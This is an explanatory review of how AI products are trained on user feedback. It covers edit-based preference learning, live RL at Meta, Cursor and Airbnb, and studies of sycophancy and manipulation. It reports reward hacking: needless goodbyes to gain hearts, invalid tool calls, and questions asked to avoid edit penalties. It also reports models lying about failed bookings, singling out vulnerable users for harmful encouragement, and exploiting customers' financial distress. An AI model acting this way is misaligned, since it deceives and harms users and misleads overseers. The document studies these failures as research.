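The researchers think the simulated users were too consistent and put in too much effort. When editing for children, GPT-4o produced texts averaging 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people. The system also misinterpreted some human edits. In one case, it recorded that a user had "shortened the summary significantly" but didn't make later summaries shorter. The groups had only 8 to 13 people each, and the methods were simpler than CIPHER, so the study doesn't show that learning from edits fails in general. But it is a good reason to test such methods on people before relying on results from simulations.

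### When a preference should stay personal

Applying a correctly inferred preference outside the situation it came from can make answers worse. Gao and colleagues tested a system that inferred one preference from a user's early edits and applied it to every document. On summaries, this led to 35% more editing than using a system that learned nothing, because the simulated user's preferences were bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful stories for news.

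Differences between people cause the same problem. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. About 50% preferred long, informative answers, 36% preferred concise ones, and 14% had no clear preference. A model that learned to write longer answers for everyone would please the largest group but annoy more than a third of these users.

Shi and colleagues deliberately focus on what most users want. For their test set, they grouped similar requests and kept only the most typical preferences in each group. This focus suits a model's default behavior, but the test can't measure how well the model serves people with unusual needs.

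*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test for how widely to apply a piece of feedback. Its system, SLIFT, splits each user reply into separate points and checks whether an answer could ignore a point and still fully satisfy the original request. If not, the point is a "Fix" and should change the model's default behavior. Otherwise it is a "Spec", a refinement that applies only under certain conditions. Unrelated, conflicting or unclear points are "Null" and change nothing.

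| Reply | Could a fully correct answer ignore it? | SLIFT's label |
|---|---|---|
| "This deletes everyone" | No | Fix |
| "Add comments, it's for trainees" | Yes | Spec |
| "I like lowercase keywords" | Yes | Spec |
| "Now write me a poem" | It's a separate request | Null |

SLIFT trains two small sets of weights on top of the original model. One learns from Fixes through a variant of SDPO, with a penalty for changing unrelated behavior. The other learns from Specs. It reads the request and the draft answer, then either keeps the draft or suggests a refinement.

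The part that handles Specs isn't given the user's identity. It could learn that material for trainees needs comments, which is useful for anyone who mentions trainees. But a request doesn't show whether the user likes lowercase keywords, so the system might apply one user's preference to others or never apply it. That kind of preference should be stored in the user's own memory.

Some developers may prefer to train a separate version of the model for each user. SDPO can do this quickly, at least in simulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 replies, the trained version beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. However, the judge considered only style and was told to ignore factual correctness, so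 the model could have become less accurate without scoring lower.

Separate versions are also expensive to maintain. Gao and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can undo safety properties that the developer tested before release, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that SDPO can't distinguish a harmless preference from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. A developer who trains a version for each user would therefore have to repeat the safety tests on each one as it changes.

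## Training a live product on user reactions

Most of the experiments so far used stored conversations, paid annotators or simulated users. In a live product, each update changes the answers people react to, and the developer then trains on those reactions. Three companies have described such systems in enough detail to compare. In the study by Han and colleagues, Meta trained its chatbot to attract more heart reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on what programmers do with the suggested code. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how support staff at Airbnb label suggested replies while they serve customers.

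| System | Signal | Time between updates | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | One experiment | Up to 28% more hearts | Needless goodbyes and less helpful answers |
| Cursor Tab (autocomplete) | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5–2 hours | 28% higher acceptance rate | No exploit reported |
| Cursor Composer (coding agent) | Kept edits and users' replies | About 5 hours | 2.28% more edits kept | Broken tool calls and needless questions |
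| Airbnb's support assistant | Preferences, reasons, relevance ratings and missing facts | Weeks, down from three months | Staff used 4.5% more suggestions | Worse citations after training on preferences alone |

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they looked at which reactions on a person's first day predicted that the person would still be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that the responses people heart cause them to stay. People who come for company may give more hearts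 and also return more often.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the researchers included 100,000 that had one, rather than the roughly 1,000 a random sample would have contained. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most satisfied users don't react. A correct database command that someone copied and ran without leaving a heart would get the same label as a useless one.

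Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave some appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from expert annotators, and 0.3 on the safety reward. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

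| Measure | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means people would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a moderate loss, but the gain was also small in absolute terms, at roughly 0.3 extra hearts per 1,000 messages.

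Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they were also most common in the training data. Responses stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style. For example, it could be expected to make the explanation of a dangerous database command friendlier, but not to make the command safer.

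### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often gave a heart when leaving a conversation they had enjoyed. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye at any time, even though a goodbye doesn't make the preceding conversation better.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you!" When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the higher weight said goodbye every time.

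Users didn't penalize this behavior enough for it to show in the hearts, which rose by 28% for the version with the most goodbyes. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations and counting words. They had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to users returning, and they acknowledge that ending conversations early may make users less likely to return. They left training directly on retention to future work.

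Lowering the weight to 0.1 removed the repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as before. Han and colleagues also suggest an untested fix, which is to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a very high heart score couldn't make up for an unhelpful answer. But this would prevent unnecessary goodbyes only if the helpfulness model scored them as unhelpful.

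A developer can also avoid training the policy on such a signal. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos. People click more on notifications with celebrities' names or specific numbers, so its developers worried that reinforcement learning would train the policy to invent such details. They trained it with supervised fine-tuning instead, and used a reward model only to choose between finished notifications. In an A/B test, the click rate still rose by 14% where the new notifications replaced the old ones. The reward model can still favor a sensational notification, but its choices don't train the policy to write more of them.

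### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers react to code with actions as well as opinions, which gives Cursor a different kind of signal. It first used live training for Tab, an autocomplete model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

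$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

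The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning estimates how to improve a model from that model's own outputs. After an update, the older outputs come from a different model. Training on them is harder and can push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses were also 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or margins of error, so it's hard to judge how much users would notice. Cursor also tracks "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. Kept code is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, but programmers also keep code with bugs they haven't found.

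### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer uses tool calls to open files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt usually led to a penalty and an invalid call did not, so training favored invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negative.

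The second exploit was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of editing. Suppose a kept edit earns one point, a rejected edit loses one, and a question earns nothing. A risky edit with a 40% chance of being kept then earns −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better.

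Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but this is intentional because an unhelpful suggestion is worse than none. But a programmer who asks Composer for a repair still needs it if Composer makes no edit. Composer is sometimes right to ask a question first, for example if a user wants to delete "inactive" accounts without saying what that means. However, the reward didn't discourage questions about requests that were already clear, and without a change the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the rate but hasn't published the new formula.

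This exploit can also make a product look better in an A/B test. For example, suppose users keep 90% of edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% on 20 risky ones. If Composer attempts every task, users keep 80% of its edits. If it asks questions instead of attempting the risky tasks, users keep 90%, although the code is no better and eight fewer tasks end in a useful edit. Cursor's published A/B results give the change in edits kept, but not the number of edits each version made. A developer should track both the share of edits kept and the number made.

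### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward but makes exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users will object because they are trying to finish their work, so each exploit becomes "a bug report".

This is partly right, because some exploits are possible only in artificial tasks. To train the next major version, Cursor removed features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model once recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code for the model to recover. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2,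 adds that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there.

Cursor's two live exploits don't support the rest of the argument. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the needless questions through monitoring, and they don't credit users with reporting either problem. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the system discarded those examples before training. Meta's results are stronger evidence against the claim, since real users saw the extra goodbyes and the number of hearts still went up. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, but a model can exploit a reward only where the reward fails to capture that.

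Later reports show that Cursor relies on much more than user reactions. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's main reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions. The researchers watched for strange habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct them. They also wrote tests for ambiguous requests and for questions the model should answer without editing anything. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, mentions tests of whether an agent knows when to ask for clarification and when to trust the user's decision. Such tests could catch the second exploit before an update reached users.

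SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product became Grok Build in November 2026.

### Detailed labels at Airbnb

Hearts and kept edits don't say why a response was good. Airbnb asked people who knew the work to explain. Its assistant searches company documents and drafts two replies to a customer. The member of staff serving that customer then does four things:

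1. Chooses the better reply and says how much better it is.
2. Records whether they used it and explains why.
3. Rates the relevance of the documents behind it.
4. Adds any policy or other information that the assistant missed.

Human reviewers and a language model then compare these labels with what the person did. For example, someone might mark a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then quote it to the customer.

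The pilot involved 40 staff and more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb used to collect labels separately from customer service, mostly in spreadsheets, and took three months to update its models. The new process reduced this to weeks. In the table, citation overlap is the number of documents cited by both the model and a human, divided by the number cited by either.

| Training labels | Relevant documents found | Helpfulness | Citation overlap | Response correctness |
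|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 63.4% | 0.658 | 0.097 | 0.851 |
| Collected separately | 67.0% | 0.691 | 0.112 | 0.868 |
| Collected during work | 70.8% | 0.713 | 0.134 | 0.882 |

More than half of the gain in helpfulness came from additional training on the older kind of label. The advantage of the new labels also depended on filtering. A language model removed 14.3% of the training examples for the document search and 34.5% of those for the reply writer. Without this filter, the system found 67.0% of the relevant documents and had a citation overlap of 0.112, the same as with labels collected separately.

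In a direct comparison, people preferred the newly trained model's replies 60% of the time and the existing system's 33%. But staff or other annotators made the judgments behind both this test and the helpfulness score. Zhao and colleagues leave measuring customer satisfaction and the time needed to solve a problem to future work.

### Does detail prevent these failures?

When Airbnb trained on preferences alone, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Airbnb would have missed this drop if it had collected only preferences. When it kept only preferred replies that staff had also used, citation overlap rose to 0.137, but helpfulness was 0.718, which erased about two-thirds of the earlier gain.

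The extra labels helped by providing a check on the preference. A reply can read well even if it doesn't rely on the right policy, but staff then have a reason not to send it to a customer. Meta's only comparable checks on hearts during training were its helpfulness and safety rewards, and because the scores were added together, a gain in hearts could outweigh a loss in helpfulness.

A model can still exploit a reward based on detailed labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those people write. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points, but after longer training the model repeated the same points. They then told the system that compared the critiques to check for repetition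 first.

Airbnb's results also don't show that its labels would remain reliable under the kind of training Meta and Cursor used. Airbnb's pilot was short, and it trained on fixed batches of preferences, which give a model less opportunity to learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward than live training does. Each of the four labelling steps took a median of one to two minutes, so someone labelling 11 cases a day would spend roughly an hour on it. A chatbot's users won't spend that long. Paid staff can, though Zhao and colleagues warn that they may tire of it.

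A developer can instead supply some of the detailed feedback. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted written hints where the model had made a mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. Training then worked much as in SDPO, with the developer's hint in place of a user's reply. This makes it easier to work out which action caused a bad result, which is especially hard when a model makes one bad call among hundreds.

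### How fast should a product update?

Frequent updates require a lot of feedback. Tab collects enough in under two hours because it receives hundreds of millions of requests a day. The NVIDIA assistant that Shukla and colleagues worked on serves more than 30,000 employees, but they describe its user feedback as limited. A few hours of it would probably give a model very little to learn from.

Live training is also inefficient, according to Cassano, because processors sit idle while the system waits for users. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, points out that a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and compare the results, but it gets only one attempt at a user's request. A bad live attempt wastes the user's time as well as computing time. The model also has to be good before live training begins, or people won't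 use it and there will be no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulations first.

Rapid updates can hide a gradual decline. A product updated every five hours would change about 34 times a week. If each update reduced the rate of useful edits by 0.2%, comparing each version only with the previous one would probably miss the decline, but the total loss after a week would be about 6.5%. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would make the decline easier to detect. Training on recent feedback alone can also cause a model to forget what it learned earlier. At Airbnb, mixing old and new labels improved the precision of document search by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with using only new labels.

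Some outcomes also take longer to appear than the update cycle allows. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Cassano expects the interval between updates to grow again as agents take on longer tasks, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work. Even then, users can react only to what they have noticed. If a database query leaves out accounts created before 2015, the programmer may keep it for months, and by then the model will have learned over many updates that the query was good.

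## When users prefer misleading or harmful answers

A programmer who keeps a database query without noticing that accounts are missing from the results sincerely approves of a wrong answer. People also approve of bad answers for other reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

An undetected error is one the user has no practical way of noticing. Enjoyed agreement is a failure in which the user likes an answer because it takes their side. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a friend may be glad to read that the friend was to blame, whether or not that's true. Delayed harm happens after the user has rated the answer. A shopper may thank an assistant for recommending a television, then discover a week later that it lacks the one feature they needed.

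Errors that users don't notice can affect their decisions without affecting their ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from versions of GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### People prefer advice that takes their side

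*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The measure excluded answers that took no clear position.

| Prompts | Models' rate of endorsement | People's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 48% above people's | 39% |
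| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 47% | – |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure matches the average of the three rows, so it is probably in percentage points rather than a ratio. The Reddit figure is 0% because the researchers picked posts whose authors the community had blamed.

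They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from those Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The table compares people who received flattering advice with those who received critical advice.

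| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with an adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the effects were about one point on the seven-point scale for being right and half a point for repair. Neither the tone nor the label changed the effect on people's judgment. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

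People nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the model. They often described the model as "objective" or "fair". Some of them, then, took the agreement they enjoyed as a sign of accuracy and missed the error, rather than knowingly choosing comfort over accuracy.

### How much harm does agreement do?

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so their results can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologize or criticism made them more willing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral model for comparison. In one study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't lead them to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

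In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 people to each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. One group then talked to an ordinary chatbot, another talked to a chatbot instructed to be more flattering, and a third decided without AI advice.

The ordinary chatbot was biased toward the user, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting their initial leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. A more flattering chatbot weakened this effect but didn't leave people further apart than no chat did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

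So users don't always reward more flattery, and flattering advice can still contain useful information. But most of these decisions involved small sums or imaginary situations, and none required anyone to admit wronging a friend. Developers should test advice about personal conflicts separately from advice about money.

### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

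| Type | Moderate | Severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

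A small Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard when the scale has only four levels. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

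The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than the average across all conversations.

They also looked for signs that the potential distortion had occurred, such as a user saying they had sent a message Claude wrote. In those cases, the ratings depended on the type of distortion.

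| Type | Ratings when there was potential for distortion | Ratings when there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment distortion | Above average | Below average |
| Action distortion | Above average | Below average |

People who sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives sometimes returned with comments such as "I regretted it instantly". Most people who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, still held it. Some people recognized delayed harm through experience, but experience didn't help those who never discovered the error.

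The drop in ratings is partly due to how cases were identified. Expressed regret was often the evidence that a user had acted against their values, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Someone who sent a drafted message and was pleased with the result would be less likely to be counted as a case.

The rated sample also probably contains too many very good and very bad conversations, in addition to the usual bias in who leaves ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Users might simply thank the model more for relationship advice than for debugging, but the researchers found consistent patterns across domains, which makes that explanation less likely.

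Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from more responses barely changed the share of risky answers. That is better than we would expect from optimizing for raw approval, but training with a reward model that doesn't penalize risky answers won't teach a model to avoid them.

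### What models learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what happens when a model trains on this kind of approval. Another language model simulated each user and rated the answers. The researchers used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

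| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error, which the user couldn't see | To say that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Support with a personal problem | Encouraging a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Advice about a harmful act the user hasn't tried before | A pleasant experience soon after the act | To play down the risks |
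| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had begun with safety training and behaved well in most settings, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. In the booking setting, users don't detect the error. When they ask political questions or seek support with personal problems, they enjoy being agreed with. When they ask for advice about a new harmful act, the harm comes later.

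In the first version of the support setting, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers then made most users independent and had them reward good advice, and gave the rest backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else appropriately. It also did this when the backgrounds didn't explicitly describe the users as gullible.

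Ordinary training was enough to cause the harm in this experiment, because the model could raise its average rating by treating the two groups differently. Nobody was deliberately abusing the ratings. The harm would also be easy to miss, since a random check of 400 conversations would include only about eight with vulnerable users.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. But they improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

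Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried training against the conversations it flagged. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning their choice of destination. GPT-4o-mini had removed the obvious lies but left subtler manipulation in the data.

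The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from simulated users. The researchers admit that the setting with new harmful acts is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. They argue that their warning still applies if even a few real users reward harmful answers, and the ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some do.

### Are larger and newer models safer?

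*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. In the support setting, larger models exploited these users much less than smaller ones did (a correlation of −0.84 with size). But larger models exploited them more when advising on new harmful acts (0.81) and answering political questions (0.72).

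The models could also earn high ratings with safe answers, for example by improving their tone. This may explain why some larger models did well without encouraging harm. Most safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful, though scores on a sycophancy test did in the setting with new harmful acts. Most of the models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the results may not apply to today's strongest models.

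Jiang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but instead of training the models, they instructed each one to persuade a company's customers to take an option it wouldn't have recommended. In one case, a customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. The model used the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

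Of the 15 models, 14 followed such instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to persuade them. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's preferred option in at most 2.1% of replies. Many recent models can therefore exploit vulnerable people when a company gives them a reason to, but it's unclear whether they would learn to do so from thumbs-up ratings.

### Asking separately about accuracy and liking

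Asking users separate questions about a model is most useful when they enjoy being agreed with. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral model. The flattering model scored higher on understanding them and recognizing their strengths but about the same on practical advice and new perspectives, a difference that a single rating would have hidden.

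The wording of the questions matters a lot. In another of their studies, people called flattering conversations more "helpful", and Cheng's participants also had more confidence in the flattering model's abilities. The word "correct" might have the same problem, because even trained annotators gave very similar scores for correctness and helpfulness in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. A developer could instead ask a narrower question, such as "Did the answer explain how your friend might see it?"

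Separate questions do little about undetected errors. A traveler who believes a false booking confirmation will say that it was both pleasant and correct.

### Asking for reasons

When users explain their ratings, developers can see what a thumbs-up was for. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer could use such votes to improve the model's tone without treating them as evidence that its advice was good.

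People can be wrong about why they prefer an answer, as the participants who called flattery "objective" were. But their stated reasons can still help developers find errors that users missed. For example, if a user writes "Thanks for booking my flight", the developer can check whether the model booked it.

### Waiting before asking for a rating

Delayed ratings address harm that appears only after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain the problem by comparing what a user expects with what actually happens. In simplified form, the values that lie behind an early and a late rating are:

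$$V_{\text{early}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{late}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible outcome, $U(s)$ is its value to the user, $b(s)$ is how likely the user thinks it is, and $P(s)$ is how likely it really is. A misleading answer can raise the early rating by changing $b$ without improving the product the user gets.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase would be worth 1 to them, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a false assurance leaves them 90% sure that a television has 8K, they expect a value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ from buying it, but they actually get −1. If they get an honest answer, they buy nothing. The shopper would therefore rate the lie above the honest answer at first, but below it after discovering that the television lacks 8K.

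The researchers trained one shopping assistant on early ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model gave these ratings during training. The researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people shopping for imaginary products. The ratings below are out of 5, and the value of a purchase ranges from −1 to 1.

| Training | Early rating | Rating after learning the outcome | Value of the purchase | Buyers who regretted it |
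|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The early ratings were almost identical, so they alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The simulation also removed the need to wait for real purchases. But the products had clear requirements that someone could verify, unlike a quarrel between friends. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products, so their later ratings couldn't show whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

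Waiting also won't help if people don't connect the harm with the advice. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about personal matters 12 times over three weeks. Users of the flattering version became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Yet they consistently rated their conversations as more helpful, so asking only about the chatbot would not have revealed the difference in satisfaction with their social lives.

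### Checking with experts

Experts can catch errors that users miss if they see what the user couldn't, such as the error message from the booking tool. They can also notice when advice about a quarrel ignores the other person's side. But random checks will often miss rare cases. If severe reality distortion occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a random sample of 400 has only about a 26% chance of including a case. Developers should therefore take extra samples from personal domains and from conversations in which the user seems distressed, and correct for the extra sampling when estimating overall rates.

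Automatic judges are cheaper but much less reliable for this purpose. Jiang and colleagues asked language models to recognize replies that used a customer's vulnerability to persuade them. Without training for the task, the models averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on types of vulnerability missing from their training data. A judge can help choose conversations for experts to read, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

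### Using outcome data

Outcome data can reveal both errors the user missed and harm that appears later, because they don't depend on what the user believes. An airline's records show whether a booking exists, and a shop's show whether the customer returned the television. If these records contradict a thumbs-up, the developer should trust the records.

A model can still exploit a badly chosen outcome measure, as Composer did when it asked questions to avoid risky edits. If the developer counts only failed bookings, a model can score well by talking people out of travelling.

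Outcomes are least useful in some of the domains where flattery is most worrying, such as personal relationships. Making up with a friend may be a good result after a misunderstanding but a bad one after abuse. Tracking outcomes would also require the developer to follow users' private lives, so asking an optional question a few weeks later is usually more appropriate.

### Whose judgment should count?

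There are good reasons to respect what users say they want, since they know their own lives. Someone who asks for comfort after a bad day may not need a list of their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning AI can disempower them by replacing those values with its own. The researchers don't consider handing over a decision harmful in itself, since patients often reasonably defer to doctors. Users may also learn to discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice brought opposing choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

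Overriding users for their own good carries another risk. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

The case for overriding a user's approval is strongest when the user lacks an important fact or someone else is harmed. For example, a traveler can't make an informed judgment about a booking error they can't see, and a friend who never gets an apology can't rate the chatbot's answer. Letting users choose between chatbots doesn't solve this, since most people who tried all three of Ibrahim's versions wanted the flattering one. In an acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues would prioritize the user's immediate safety over autonomy.

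A developer can respect a user's preference without training the model on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta reduced the role of user approval in training its chatbots. Meta's developers found that thumbs-up, like hearts, often came at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and rarely followed a useful clarifying question. They used predicted thumbs-up as one of several scores for ranking finished answers rather than training on the predictions directly.

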